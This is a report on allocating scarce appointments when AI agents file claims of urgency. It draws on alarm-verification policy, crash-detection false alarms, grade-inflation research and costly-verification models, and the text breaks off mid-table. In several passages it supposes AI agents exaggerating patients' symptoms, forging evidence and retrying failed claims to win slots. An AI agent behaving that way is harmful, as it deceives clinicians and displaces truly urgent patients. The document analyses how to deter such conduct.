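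Verified response usually exempts panic and hold-up alarms, because nobody can reasonably ask a shopkeeper to confirm a robbery in progress. In Salt Lake City these made up most of the remaining alarm calls, and about 99% of those calls were still false. An exemption also gives alarm companies a reason to label ordinary alarms as duress calls, so the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises cities to forbid this.

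The alarm industry has opposed the policy. SIAC (2013), an industry coalition, called the policing guide dated and argued that other programmes could reduce unnecessary calls while keeping the police response. Verification also moves the cost of a false alarm from taxpayers, who had covered most of it, to the alarm's owner.

### Phones and cars that call for help

In 2022 Apple released a phone that calls emergency services when it detects what seems to be a severe car crash, unless the user cancels within a short countdown. Skiers' sudden stops and falls can trigger these calls, and skiers often don't hear the countdown on a phone buried in their clothes. During one weekend that December, dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic calls from phones and watches on the county's ski slopes. According to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens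 of automated 911 calls* (2023), none was a real emergency. The county's monthly total rose from 111 in November to 524 in January, as The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reports.

Dispatchers in Summit County followed up on every call. If the skier didn't answer, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. Dispatchers in Grand County, which received 20 to 30 such calls a day, often judged from the call itself that nothing was wrong and didn't ring back. That saved time but relied on an unconscious skier being noticed some other way.

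Officials disagreed about how much harm the false crash calls did. Summit County's dispatch director said they were diverting help from people who needed it, while Grand County's sheriff found them time-consuming but said they hadn't affected operations. Neither gave figures for how long real callers had waited. In a Minnesota county with only one dispatcher on duty at a time, staff had spent nearly 30 hours on false crash calls, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

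Apple could try to fix the problem on millions of phones at once. Summit County's sheriff saw no drop in false alerts after an early update, but later ones refined the detection further, according to Jalopnik's *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car*. But false alerts continued. A fire department in rural Manitoba received four crash alerts in 2024 and eight in 2025. It had already received 12 in 2026 when its chief described the problem, and only four of those were real. Many of the false ones came from phones left on car roofs. HeadTopics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge* reports that the department no longer sends its full team to these alerts. One of the real alerts, from a fiery collision between two trucks, got the crew moving before anyone had phoned.

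European cars have a similar system called eCall. In 15 countries that supplied figures for 2024, only about 15% of calls (53,682 of 356,746) were real emergencies, according to EENA's *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025). Seglsten (2026) reports in *De aller fleste Ecall-alarmer er falske* that 92% of the alarms in Norway were false.

In Britain in 2024, about three quarters of the eCall emergency calls that people made by pressing a button in the car were false, compared with a third of those triggered by the car's sensors, according to the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). A sensor's report of a crash was therefore better evidence than a person's request for help, though some people may have pressed the button by accident.

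Requiring confirmation is riskier for car crashes than for burglaries. EENA, the association for Europe's emergency number, points out that eCall is most valuable when the people in the car can't speak. If dispatchers wait for someone to answer, they may screen out exactly those people.

### When the allocator sees only text

Emergency departments and alarm calls show how allocators respond to claims that are usually wrong, and how much that response depends on being able to check the claims. We can't use them to estimate how often AI agents will overstate need on purpose, because faulty alarms and sincere patients' mistakes aren't deliberate.

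A family doctor reading online forms has the patient's complaint and perhaps a pain score, but none of the measurements a nurse would take. This is especially dangerous for people who understate their need. If a patient with a high fever types "back still bad", the doctor has no reason to hurry, whereas a nurse who took the patient's temperature would probably move them up the queue.

Overstating is also easier in writing. In front of a nurse, pretending to be too weak to sit up takes some nerve, and the patient may have to keep it up. An agent can add "crushing chest pain" to a form without the patient acting at all. A phone call gives the doctor some of the evidence missing from a form, because a caller who is badly short of breath can't finish a sentence. The doctor loses that evidence if an agent makes the call.

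Verified response worked for burglar alarms partly because guards can see a broken door and cost less than police officers. But a clinician usually has to examine a patient to find out whether their foot is really numb.

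## Grade inflation as a precedent for loyal intermediaries

A patient's agent favors the patient, much as a college favors its own students when it grades them. Employers can't see how able a graduate is, so they rely on grades from an institution that knows the graduate well and gains when its graduates succeed. Colleges have inflated grades for decades, and a few have tried to stop.

### Why a college gives undeserved A's

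*A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) models a college that knows which of its students are strong. Employers know only how many A's it gave. A large number could mean a strong class or a lenient college, and the college can exploit that doubt.

Suppose North College has 100 graduates a year. Strong and weak years are equally likely, with 60 strong students in a strong year and 40 in a weak one. Employers would pay $72,000 to a graduate they knew to be strong and $45,000 to one they knew to be weaker. In a strong year North gives 60 A's, all deserved. In a weak year it can honestly give 40, or it can give 60 and pass off 20 weaker students as strong, so that only 67% of the A's are deserved.

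If employers took every A at face value, North would always give 60 A's. But employers in the model know that North sometimes inflates, though not in which years, so when they see 60 A's they pay each A student according to the share of such A's that are deserved on average. Inflation therefore makes a strong student's A worth less.

How often North inflates depends on how much it cares about its strong students. Chan and colleagues assume that a college cares more about strong students than weaker ones because eminent graduates bring it money and prestige. Suppose a dollar of pay for a strong student matters four times as much to North as a dollar for a weaker one. North then inflates in half of its weak years. Employers who see 60 A's estimate that 89% are deserved, and they offer $69,000. At that salary, inflating in a weak year raises the pay of 20 weaker students by $24,000 each and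 lowers the pay of 40 strong ones by $3,000 each. Because North gives the strong students' loss four times the weight, the gain and the loss are equal, and it has no reason to inflate more or less often.

North would be better off if it could prove that it graded honestly. In weak years, inflating grades gains it nothing on balance, and in strong years all 60 strong students earn $3,000 less than they are worth. But promising to grade honestly wouldn't help, because once employers believed the promise, North would gain by breaking it.

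By the same reasoning, a college inflates grades more if some employers take them at face value, and less if employers might detect the inflation. The risk of detection works like a lying cost. Chan and colleagues suspect that an undeserved A is easier to expose in physics than in sociology, which may be why inflation is often worse outside the sciences.

### How leniency spreads

In the same example, South College has the same mix of strong and weak years as North. Four times out of five, the two colleges have the same kind of year, perhaps because the state of the economy affects who goes to college. Employers can therefore compare their grades. If both give 60 A's, it was probably a strong year, but if North gives 60 and South gives 40, North looks lenient.

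The comparison is less useful if South inflates too. The table below shows how employers judge North's 60 A's when North inflates, assuming it does so in half of its weak years. The true share of deserved A's is 67% in every row.

| How often South inflates in its weak years | Chance that South also gives 60 A's | Share of North's A's that employers think are deserved, on average | Average offer to North's A students |
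|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 81% | $67,000 |
| Half the time | 60% | 86% | $68,250 |
| Always | 100% | 89% | $69,000 |

North needs an average offer of $69,000 to make inflating worthwhile. If South never inflated, employers would trust North's A's enough to offer that much only if North inflated in no more than 17% of its weak years. That limit would rise to 33% if South inflated half the time, and to 50% if South always did. Inflation at one college therefore makes it easier for the other to inflate, even though their graduates never compete for the same jobs in this model.

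When each college adjusts to the other, both inflate in about 23% of their weak years. That is less than half the rate for a college that employers have to judge on its own, so comparing two colleges still restrains inflation. A triage doctor could also compare agents and notice that one reports numbness far more often than the rest, if the forms showed which agent had written them. This comparison wouldn't work if most agents ran on the same model and exaggerated together.

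### Compression at the top

The model has only two grades, so it leaves out compression, the bunching of grades at the top of a scale. At Harvard, the best-documented current case, A's rose from 24% of all grades in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025 (Claybaugh 2025, *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*).

In a class of 100 where the A's always go to the best students, an employer picking at random among the A's would have had a 42% chance of getting one of the top ten at the 2005 rate of A's, but only a 17% chance at the 2025 rate. Grades still separate the bottom 40 students from the rest, but they have become less informative about the best students, just as inflated urgent claims are least informative about the neediest patients.

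A Harvard student needed a grade point average of 3.989 out of 4 to graduate with highest honours in 2025. *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), by Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading, notes that eligibility now depends on averages carried to five decimal places, and that such small differences reflect chance more than performance. Because a single A-minus can keep a student from getting honours, many students choose courses that seem to guarantee an A over ones that interest them more.

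People who used to rely on grades have turned to other evidence. Some of Harvard's prize committees use confidential letters to find out which A students stood out. Deans of medical and law schools told Harvard that they rely on admissions tests more than they would like. Many employers test applicants' skills themselves, and the share of American employers who screen by GPA has fallen from 73% before the pandemic to 42%. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading links this decline to rising grades, though employers may have had other reasons.

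Admissions officers and employers also ask people they know, which favours students with connections. The college's name may count for more too. In Chan and colleagues' model, employers find a long list of A's more believable from a college that often has strong classes, so elite colleges can inflate more. Strong students without connections at little-known colleges lose the most, because top grades used to help them stand out.

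### Harvard's cap on A's

About half the faculty in Claybaugh's survey said they could not give the grades students had earned. Professors compete for students, and many fear that strict grading will bring poor course evaluations, which can affect their careers. A professor who grades strictly while others do not takes on these risks without restoring the meaning of an A.

After Claybaugh's report came out in October 2025, the share of A's fell by nearly seven percentage points, according to Fox News, although no rule had changed. The grading subcommittee doubted that persuasion would work for long, because strict graders would still be at a disadvantage. In February 2026 it proposed limiting A's in each course to 20% of the students plus four, so a class of ten could have six A's and a class of 100 could have 24. The limit would bring the overall share of A's down to about a third. Professors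 could give as many A-minuses as they liked. A course could opt out only by replacing letter grades with "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory".

The subcommittee also wanted Harvard to award honours by average percentile rank instead of GPA. In a course with n students, the student who is r-th from the bottom gets

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

and students with the same grade share the average of their ranks. If 20 students out of 100 get an A and the rest get an A-minus, an A-minus puts a student at about the 40th percentile. If 70 get an A, an A-minus puts a student at about the 15th. The calculation thus takes account of how generous each professor is.

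In May 2026 the faculty approved the cap by 458 votes to 201 and the percentile ranking by 498 to 157, according to *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The faculty rejected a "satisfactory-plus" grade for courses that opt out. The cap and the ranking take effect in fall 2027, a year later than the subcommittee first proposed.

Claybaugh has urged professors to follow the cap as early as this fall. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026) reports that some teachers of performance courses are switching to more concrete criteria and others may drop letter grades. In *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), the student newspaper's editorial board objects that a common standard doesn't require a common distribution, especially in courses that only exceptional students take.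 About 73% of graduating seniors who answered a survey opposed the cap, according to The Indian Express' *Harvard University has an A-grade problem*. Rinard, a philosophy professor, admits in *I Voted for the Cap on A’s* (2026) that the cap has many downsides, but voted for it because the share of A's in philosophy courses had risen from 30% to 66% in a decade.

Chan and colleagues' model supports part of the editorial board's objection. If North had to give exactly 40 A's every year, all of them would be deserved, but in strong years 20 strong students would get B's. Employers couldn't tell them from the weaker students and would offer everyone with a B about $49,500. With these numbers, North would do worse under the limit than by inflating, although Chan and colleagues find that a fixed limit helps in other cases. A limit on urgent claims would have the same flaw in a week with unusually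 many emergencies.

### What an earlier cap did

Harvard's cap is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but economists have studied an earlier one at Wellesley, a women's college near Boston. From fall 2004, the average grade in its introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students was not supposed to exceed a B+. Economics and most science departments already met this limit. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares these departments with those that had to lower their grades.

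In the affected departments, the chance of a straight A fell by 14 percentage points, from about 29%. Professors gave more B's but almost no additional very low grades, so the cap reduced grade compression. Butcher and colleagues didn't test whether employers learned more from the new grades.

Students responded by choosing other departments. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by about 19% relative to the others, and the number of students majoring in those departments fell by about 30%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the loss, because a student who switches departments lowers the count in the affected departments and also raises it in the departments they are compared with. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor also fell by 5 percentage points, from 61%.

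The developer of an honest AI agent could face the same pressure. If the agent described every sore back accurately, users who waited longer for an appointment might rate the agent poorly or switch to a pushier one. Claybaugh reports that grades only weakly predict professors' ratings at Harvard, so professors there may worry too much. But the Wellesley result is better evidence of cause and effect, because a new rule lowered the grades.

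The cap lowered grades in the affected departments by an average of 0.17 points on a four-point scale, but by 0.36 for Black students and about 0.3 for students with the lowest entry test scores. Butcher and colleagues suggest that grade compression had been hiding existing gaps, in which case the college could now see who needed academic support. They also consider the possibility that the added pressure over grades harmed some students' performance.

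Wellesley students worried about competing with graduates of more lenient colleges, and pointed to online job applications that wouldn't accept a GPA below 3.5. The college dropped the cap in fall 2019 (Shennan, 2019, *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy*).

A grades also rose at Princeton, from 30% in 1974 to 48% in 2003, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Grading, Unbound*, and in 2004 the university set a limit of 35%. The Los Angeles Times' *At Harvard University, earning straight A’s is about to get harder* (2026) reports that Princeton dropped the limit after a decade, following complaints that it hurt students applying for jobs and graduate school. By 2024–25, 66.7% of grades were A-minus or better, according to Reason's *60% of Harvard Grades Were A's in 2025* (2026).

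In 1996, Cornell instead began publishing the median grade in each course so that readers could tell an easy A from a hard one. Butcher and colleagues cite research showing that more students then chose leniently graded courses, which made grades rise faster. An allocator that published how often each agent's urgent claims succeeded might likewise lead users to choose the agents that exaggerate most effectively.

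### Where the comparison breaks down

Grades can rise because students are doing better work. The Harvard Crimson (2025) notes that Harvard's 2023 report on grading allowed for this possibility, while Claybaugh's 2025 report called grades inflated without that reservation. Harvard students reported working 6.3 hours outside class per course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. But many professors think the quality of the work no longer matches the grades.

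Colleges that are free to inflate grades may invest more in education, according to a model by the economists Raphael Boleslavsky and Christopher Cotton described on VoxEU. Employers can end up better off even though the grades are less informative. Triage has no equivalent benefit, because the counterpart of better-educated students would be patients with more urgent needs.

Harvard also reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction", which only some students in a class can have, however good they all are. Urgency isn't relative in this way. If 60 of Monday's patients have a compressed nerve, all 60 are urgent.

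The biggest difference is how quickly the harm occurs. If A grades aren't capped, a professor can give one student an undeserved A without taking one from another. Strong students lose out only as employers come to trust the grade less, and in Chan and colleagues' model their loss is limited to lower pay. An urgent claim that takes the last same-day appointment displaces another patient at once, even if the doctor still trusts every form. The model therefore helps explain why doctors would come to discount urgent claims, but it omits the direct harm of losing a place in the queue.

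Colleges also have a reason for restraint that a patient's agent lacks. North holds back because part of the harm from its inflation falls on its own strong students. An agent that serves one patient has no other users to protect, and if the doctor can't tell which agent wrote a form, the loss of trust falls on every patient in the inbox. *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (Yang and Yip, 2003) describes a more similar case, in which each university ignores how its own inflation lowers the average quality of students with good grades. A developer with many users at the same practice would be more like North if its name appeared on the forms, because exaggerating for the others would then hurt its truly urgent users.

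## How allocators can check claims when checks are scarce

A doctor's practice can check some of the claims of urgency it receives. How many it needs to check depends on how much patients gain by claiming urgency and what happens to those who fail a check.

### How much checking makes honesty pay

Suppose an urgent claim wins a same-day slot with probability 0.9 and an ordinary claim with probability 0.3. The practice checks a share c of the urgent claims that are about to win. A check always reveals the truth, and a patient who fails one gets no slot. Someone who overstates then wins with probability 0.9 × (1 − c). Honesty pays at least as well as lying if

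0.9 × (1 − c) ≤ 0.3, which means c ≥ 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 2/3

So the practice must check two thirds of the urgent claims that win a slot. It can ignore the losing claims, because a lie that doesn't win a slot gains the patient nothing.

Now suppose that failing a check also costs the patient twice the value of a slot, perhaps through a long ban from online booking. A winning liar gains one slot if nobody checks and loses the equivalent of two if somebody does. The condition becomes 0.9 × (1 − 3c) ≤ 0.3, and the share falls to 2/9, or about 22%. In general, if urgent claims win with probability H, ordinary ones with probability L, and the penalty is worth P slots,

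c ≥ (1 − L/H) / (1 + P)

| Chance that an ordinary claim wins (urgent: 0.9) | Share to check if a liar only loses the slot | Share to check if a liar also pays twice its value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 30% |
| 0 | 100% | 33% |

The bigger the reward for urgency, the more checking the practice needs. If it gave ordinary patients no chance, it would have to check every winning urgent claim or punish liars. Doubling the ordinary patient's chance from 0.3 to 0.6 would halve the checking.

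Patients' dislike of lying also reduces the need for checks. If overstating bothers patients as much as losing 15% of a slot, the practice can deter it by checking half of the winning urgent claims instead of two thirds. If agents remove that discomfort, the practice has to spend more staff time to check two thirds.

When the policy works, the checks look wasteful. If 100 patients are truly urgent and nobody lies, 90 of them win slots, and the practice makes 60 checks that all confirm what the patient said. A manager who saw that record might stop the checks, which would make lying worthwhile again. The models below avoid this problem by assuming that the allocator commits to a rule in advance and sticks to it. They are also mostly designed to achieve complete honesty, which isn't always worth what it takes, as the queueing model with random inspections suggested.

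### One slot and a favored claimant

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, found the best rule for giving away a single good when each check uses some of the allocator's resources. Everyone wants the good, nobody can pay for it, and a check always reveals the truth. The allocator wants to maximize the value of the allocation minus the resources spent on checks.

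The best rule has a favored claimant, who gets the good without a check unless somebody else claims a value above a threshold. If somebody does, the allocator checks whoever made the highest claim, and that person gets the good if the claim is true. (Where checks cost different amounts, the allocator subtracts the cost from each claim before comparing them.)

Suppose Ann and Ben both want a doctor's last slot of the day. Each has a need between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and a check uses staff time worth 8 points of need. The doctor favors Ann, so she gets the slot without a check if Ben reports less than 40. If he reports more than 40, the doctor checks whoever reported the greater need.

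The threshold is 40 because, when Ben's need is 40, checking and not checking are worth the same to the doctor on average. Giving Ann the slot unchecked is worth 50 points on average. Checking first and giving the slot to the needier of the two is worth 58 on average, minus 8 for the check, which is also 50.

Neither can gain by lying. Ben never gets the slot without passing a check. If Ben's claim is low, Ann gets the slot whatever she says, and if it is high, she has to pass a check. The rule yields 60.8 points on average, compared with 58.7 if the doctor always checked the higher claim and 50 for a coin toss. Skipping the check when Ben's claim is low sometimes gives the slot to the less needy patient, but the saving from fewer checks outweighs that loss.

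In this example it makes no difference which of them the doctor favors, so the doctor could flip a coin. In general, the best choice tends to be someone whose need is probably high, whose need is fairly certain, or whose claim is hard to check. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out the drawback that claimants have a reason to make their claims harder to check if doing so would make them the favorite. An agent could do this by filling a form with details that take a long time to confirm.

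The doctor in this example also knows how likely each level of need is. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, drop that assumption and look for the rule that does best in the worst case. An allocator who knows only the range of each person's possible needs should favor the person with the highest minimum, and start checking when someone else's claim, minus the cost of the check, exceeds that minimum.

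The proof by Ben-Porath and colleagues also extends the two-thirds calculation to any number of priority levels. Since a check always exposes a lie, a false claim of 90 is equally likely to succeed whether the patient's true need is 10 or 60. The allocator therefore only has to ensure that no liar wins more often than the honest claimants who win least often. If honest claimants at the bottom level win 30% of the time and those at a middle level win 60% of the time, the allocator must check half of the middle level's winners.

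### More slots than checks

A practice usually has many appointment slots and may have a nurse who can make a fixed number of calls to check claims before the clinic opens. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, study an allocator with m identical goods and fewer than m checks. The only limit on checking is the number of checks. If the allocator served the m highest claims, people with small needs would have a reason to lie, because they would get nothing by being honest and some of the winners would not be checked.

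Under the best rule, the allocator serves high claims first, checks some of them, and gives out whatever is left by lottery. The lottery gives people with small needs a reason to be honest, just as the 0.3 chance did for the ordinary patient.

The smallest interesting case has three patients, two slots and one check, with needs again ranging from 0 to 100. The allocator uses two cutoffs, at about 35 and 45. A patient who reports more than 45 gets a slot if the report is one of the two highest. A patient who reports between 35 and 45 gets a slot only if the report is the highest.

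| Reports | Slots given on need | Slots left for the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 20 | 80 and 60 | none |
| 80, 40, 20 | 80 | one |
| 40, 30, 20 | 40 | one |
| 30, 20, 10 | none | two |

The doctor then checks one of the patients who won on need, choosing at random but with higher odds for higher claims. Anyone who fails gets nothing. The lottery gives an honest patient with the smallest need a 35% chance of a slot overall. A false claim of 100 would always win on need, so by the earlier formula the doctor has to check it 65% of the time (1 − 0.35).

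With this rule, the needs of the two patients served add up to 122.3 points on average. A plain lottery would give 100, and a doctor who knew everyone's true need could reach 125. A single check thus recovers about nine tenths of what the doctor loses by not knowing. Much of that gain comes from the cutoffs, because checking the highest claim and holding a lottery for the other slot would give only 112.5.

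Unlike the favored-claimant rule, this rule makes honesty the better choice only on average, over all the claims that other people might make. If a patient with a need of 20 knew that the other two had reported 80 and 60, the honest report would lose, while a false 100 might get through unchecked. Erlanson and Kleiner show that no version of their best rule can avoid this problem. The practice would therefore have to hide its queue, and agents that could infer how busy it was from waiting times or other users' results could lie when it would help.

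### When claims arrive one at a time

Erlanson and Kleiner's doctor reads all the forms before deciding, but in *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026), claimants arrive one at a time and the allocator must accept or refuse each one immediately.

With the same three patients, two slots and one check, the doctor could give the first patient a slot without a check and save the check for the second. Alternatively, the doctor could check the first patient if the report is above 50 and refuse a slot otherwise. Both policies are worth 112.5 points. Taori proves that such a tie occurs whenever slots outnumber checks, because the gain from being selective now equals the value the check would have had later. When there are as many checks as slots, checking high claims is strictly better.

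In this small case, deciding on the spot therefore loses about 10 of the 22 points that a check could add to a plain lottery. A practice that collected requests for an hour before deciding would use its checks better, but a patient with a stroke can't wait that long.

According to *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, the allocator should turn away claims below a cutoff when patients and slots both keep arriving. The cutoff rises when checks take more resources or when more people arrive. Resource-intensive checks would therefore keep out some people with moderate needs even if every claim were true.

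### Claims that can't change the outcome

An allocator can also save checks by working out which claims matter. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) studies school systems that give students priority for having a sibling at the school or living nearby. Students apply to their favorite school, which provisionally keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and this repeats until nobody has a new application to make.

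A school needs to check a student's claim only if the claim could change whether that student gets in. Suppose a school has two seats and ranks three students by lottery number. The first student claims a small priority, the second claims none, and the third claims a large one. The first student gets in whether or not the claim is true, so the school needs to check only the third student's claim. After each check, the school reassesses which remaining claims could matter, because one result can make others irrelevant.

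In simulations with 1,000 students and 50 schools, students made an average of 4,214 priority claims. Checking a claim only when the student applied to the school concerned took 1,577 checks. Checking only claims that could cross the cutoff took 1,000 and produced the same admissions. All the claims in these simulations were true.

This method needs many more checks when some claims are false. If a practice has 100 same-day slots and receives 100 urgent claims, all true, it needs at most 100 checks. If a tenth of the other 900 patients also claim urgency, the practice receives 190 urgent claims and needs 189 checks on average to confirm 100 true ones. The method therefore saves many checks when people are mostly honest, but far fewer when false claims are common, which is when an allocator wants to check.

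Bansal and colleagues show that checking only the people who end up with a place can miss a false claim that changed who went where. Mia and Leo both want Hill School, Zoe wants Lake School, and each school has one seat. Leo falsely claims priority at Hill and takes the seat from Mia. Mia then applies to Lake and outranks Zoe there, so Zoe applies to Hill, where her genuine priority beats Leo's false one. Leo ends up with nothing, but his lie has left Mia and Zoe each at the school the other wanted. Checking the final winners would turn up only Zoe's claim, which is true.

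A housing office that matches families to flats could have the same problem. So could a group of clinics that passes patients on when full, if a false claim sends someone elsewhere before the clinic discovers it.

### Dividing a fund instead of handing out slots

An allocator with a hardship fund or a home care budget can give everyone something, and the way they divide the money affects how many claims they have to audit. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, compares rules for dividing a fund too small to meet every claim. Under constrained equal awards, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed.

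Suppose ten households each have $100 of documented need, and some have another $300 that is hard to document. The fund holds $1,600. If four households claim $400 and six claim $100, constrained equal awards pays $250 to each of the four and $100 to each of the six. A household that needs only $100 could therefore gain $150 by becoming the fourth to claim $400. If the fund instead paid in proportion to claims, the gain would be $207, partly because an honest $100 claim would not be paid in full.

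The share of high claims that the fund has to audit is

gain / (gain + penalty)

With a penalty of $150, that comes to 50% under constrained equal awards and at least 58% under proportional division. As the penalty approaches zero, both approach 100%. Ertemel proves that constrained equal awards needs the fewest audits of any rule that treats equal claims equally, never pays more than the claim, and never withholds money while claims remain unmet.

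The proof also requires an unusual audit rule, under which the fund audits either all the high claims or none of them. If the fund instead decided at random for each household separately, catching one liar would free up money for any liar it missed, and households could still gain by lying. Ertemel's result assumes that every audit finds the truth and that claimants have only two levels of need.

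Audits in that model cost honest households nothing. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) instead makes claimants pay to support their claims, and the advantage disappears. A household with a genuine $400 need receives $250 in the example, so it has no reason to pay for proof of the last $150 and would claim less than it needs. The paper shows that neither constrained equal awards nor proportional division can guarantee truthful claims if proving an honest claim costs anything.

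They find that a different rule can work if costs stay within limits that depend on the number of claimants. With two claimants, proving a true claim may cost at most 50 cents per dollar claimed, and making a false claim must cost at least 50 cents per dollar. With ten, the limits are 10 cents and 90 cents. An office that made the paperwork harder for everyone could easily push the cost of honest proof past 10 cents.

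### When cheaper checks leave everyone worse informed

Besides making claims easier to produce, AI could make them easier to check, for instance by comparing a form with a medical record. But claimants may respond by providing less evidence of their own. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, describe conditions in which this loss of evidence outweighs the benefit of easier checks.

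In a hypothetical example, an agency refers patients to several clinics and wants the clinics to accept them. Of every 100 cases, 20 are urgent, and a clinic accepts a case if it thinks the chance of urgency is at least one half. The agency pays for a preliminary test that rules out 60 of the 80 non-urgent cases. Each of the remaining 40 cases has an even chance of being urgent, which is just enough for a clinic to accept it.

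Each clinic can also investigate a case itself. The burden of investigating varies from case to case, from nothing up to the equivalent of the harm from one wrong decision. Under these conditions, a clinic investigates 20 of the 40 remaining cases and turns away the 10 that prove not to be urgent. It accepts the other 20 on trust and is wrong about half of them.

Now suppose investigations cost half as much. If the agency kept testing, each clinic would investigate all 40 remaining cases and accept only the 20 urgent ones. Testing costs the agency the equivalent of 15 acceptances, so its net gain would be 5. If it stopped testing and sent all 100 cases without evidence, each clinic would investigate the 40 that are cheapest to check and accept the 8 urgent ones it found. The agency gains more this way, so it stops testing.

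| | Before | After checks become cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cases ruled out by the agency's test | 60 | 0 |
| Cases that each clinic investigates | 20 | 40 |
| Cases in which the clinic knows the truth | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 12 |
| Agency's acceptances, less testing costs | 15 | 8 |

The clinics investigate twice as often but know less. They spend slightly less on investigations in total, but the savings don't make up for mistakenly turning away two more urgent patients. The agency is worse off too. It would gain by promising to keep testing if the clinics promised to investigate less, but a clinic with cheap checks and an uncertain case has a strong incentive to investigate.

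This happens only for some combinations of costs and beliefs. For others, cheaper checks lead the sender to reveal more. The model also differs from a triage inbox, because the agency can't lie about its test results and commits to a testing policy before it sees the case. But it shows why an allocator shouldn't judge a new checking tool by the number of checks it makes. A practice would also need to know whether patients and their agents had stopped attaching evidence they used to send.

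### Where the theory breaks down in an emergency

All these rules assume that checking a claim before deciding delays nobody. In *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions*, Sun, Argon and Ziya study a lone provider who must choose between assessing patients and treating them. Assessing a patient reveals how urgent the case is but delays treatment for that patient and everyone else.

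Checking claims can add more delay than the overstatement it prevents. In the model clinic with one doctor and two lines, if everyone is honest and the doctor spends two minutes checking each urgent claim, the ordinary wait rises from 55 minutes to about 69. It would rise only to 60 if the doctor checked nobody and a tenth of the non-urgent patients overstated their need. With checking, truly urgent patients would wait nearly eight minutes, including their own check, instead of 5.5. Checking everyone who claims urgency is worthwhile in that clinic only if it prevents much more overstatement than this, or if someone other than the doctor can do it.

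Real checks also miss some false claims. If a phone call exposed only 80% of them, the practice in the first example would have to check 83% of its winning urgent claims instead of 67%. If calls exposed fewer than two thirds, even checking everyone wouldn't remove the incentive to lie, because a liar would still win more often than an honest patient with an ordinary problem. A caller who asks whether the foot is numb learns little from a patient whose agent has already suggested the answer. Forged evidence, such as an altered photo or an invented doctor's letter, would lower the detection rate further.

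A heavier penalty can make up for weak checks. With a penalty worth two slots, the practice could rely on calls that expose only half of false claims, as long as it checked 44% of the winners. But it would also penalize some honest patients whose evidence looked wrong.

A practice may be unwilling to punish anyone. Even the mildest penalty in the first example, losing the slot, leaves a patient worse off than telling the truth would have, because they forfeit the 30% chance of a slot that an ordinary claim would have given them. Many doctors would instead put the patient back in the ordinary line. Patients would then have nothing to lose by trying an urgent claim first, and the practice could deter them only by checking every urgent claim.

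Discovering the truth during the appointment doesn't help if the patient keeps the appointment. The South African doctors who found that a complaint didn't match its triage color usually treated the patient anyway. In the first example, even if the doctor discovered every lie, a liar would have to lose two thirds of the slot's value before honesty became the better choice. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) offers a partial answer for a single prize with many claimants. The allocator shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random. If a liar who is caught loses only a fifth of the prize's value, honest people below the threshold need at least 80% of the chance of winning that people above it have, or they would do better by lying. That leaves hardly any priority for the needy.

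An agent can also file a new claim as soon as the old one fails. In Taori's model, claimants leave for good if the allocator refuses them, and the other models also give each person one chance. Suppose the practice checks two thirds of winning urgent claims, so that each false claim has a 30% chance of getting a slot. If each attempt is independent, a patient whose agent tries three times has a 66% chance of getting a slot, and one whose agent tries five times has an 83% chance. To keep the combined chance at 30%, the practice would have to check about 88% of winning urgent claims if agents try three times, and 96% if they try ten times.

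The practice could ignore the next claim from anyone who failed a check, provided it could tell that both claims came from the same person. But a patient who exaggerated a sore back at nine o'clock can lose feeling in a foot by noon, and the practice would then ignore the claim it most needed to read.

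## Who is harmed when allocators demand more proof

The practice would ignore that patient because of an earlier exaggeration, but it can also turn away people who have never exaggerated. Most of the verification rules assume that a true claim always passes a check. A real check relies on evidence, such as a photo, a doctor's letter or a convincing answer on the phone, and some urgent patients can't supply it. If agents get better at producing evidence for false claims, the practice will ask for more and turn away more of these patients.

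### What a stricter standard does

In the example of the thousand claimants, 100 people are truly urgent. If half of the other 900 overstate their need, the practice receives 450 overstated claims as well as the 100 real ones. Suppose its check passes 90% of the real claims and 20% of the overstated ones. It then accepts 90 of each, which raises the share of real claims from about 18% to half, but it also turns away 10 people who urgently need care.

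If agents learn to produce more convincing false evidence and 60% of the overstated claims pass, the practice accepts 360 claims, and only a quarter of them are real.

To get back to one half, the practice needs a standard that lets through as many true claims as overstated ones. If a is the share of true claims that pass and b is the share of overstated claims that pass,

100a = 450b, which means b = 2a/9

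A standard that passes 60% of the true claims can therefore pass only about 13% of the overstated ones. It would turn away 40 urgent people.

| | True claims accepted | Overstated claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are real | Urgent people turned away | Urgent people who get one of 100 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
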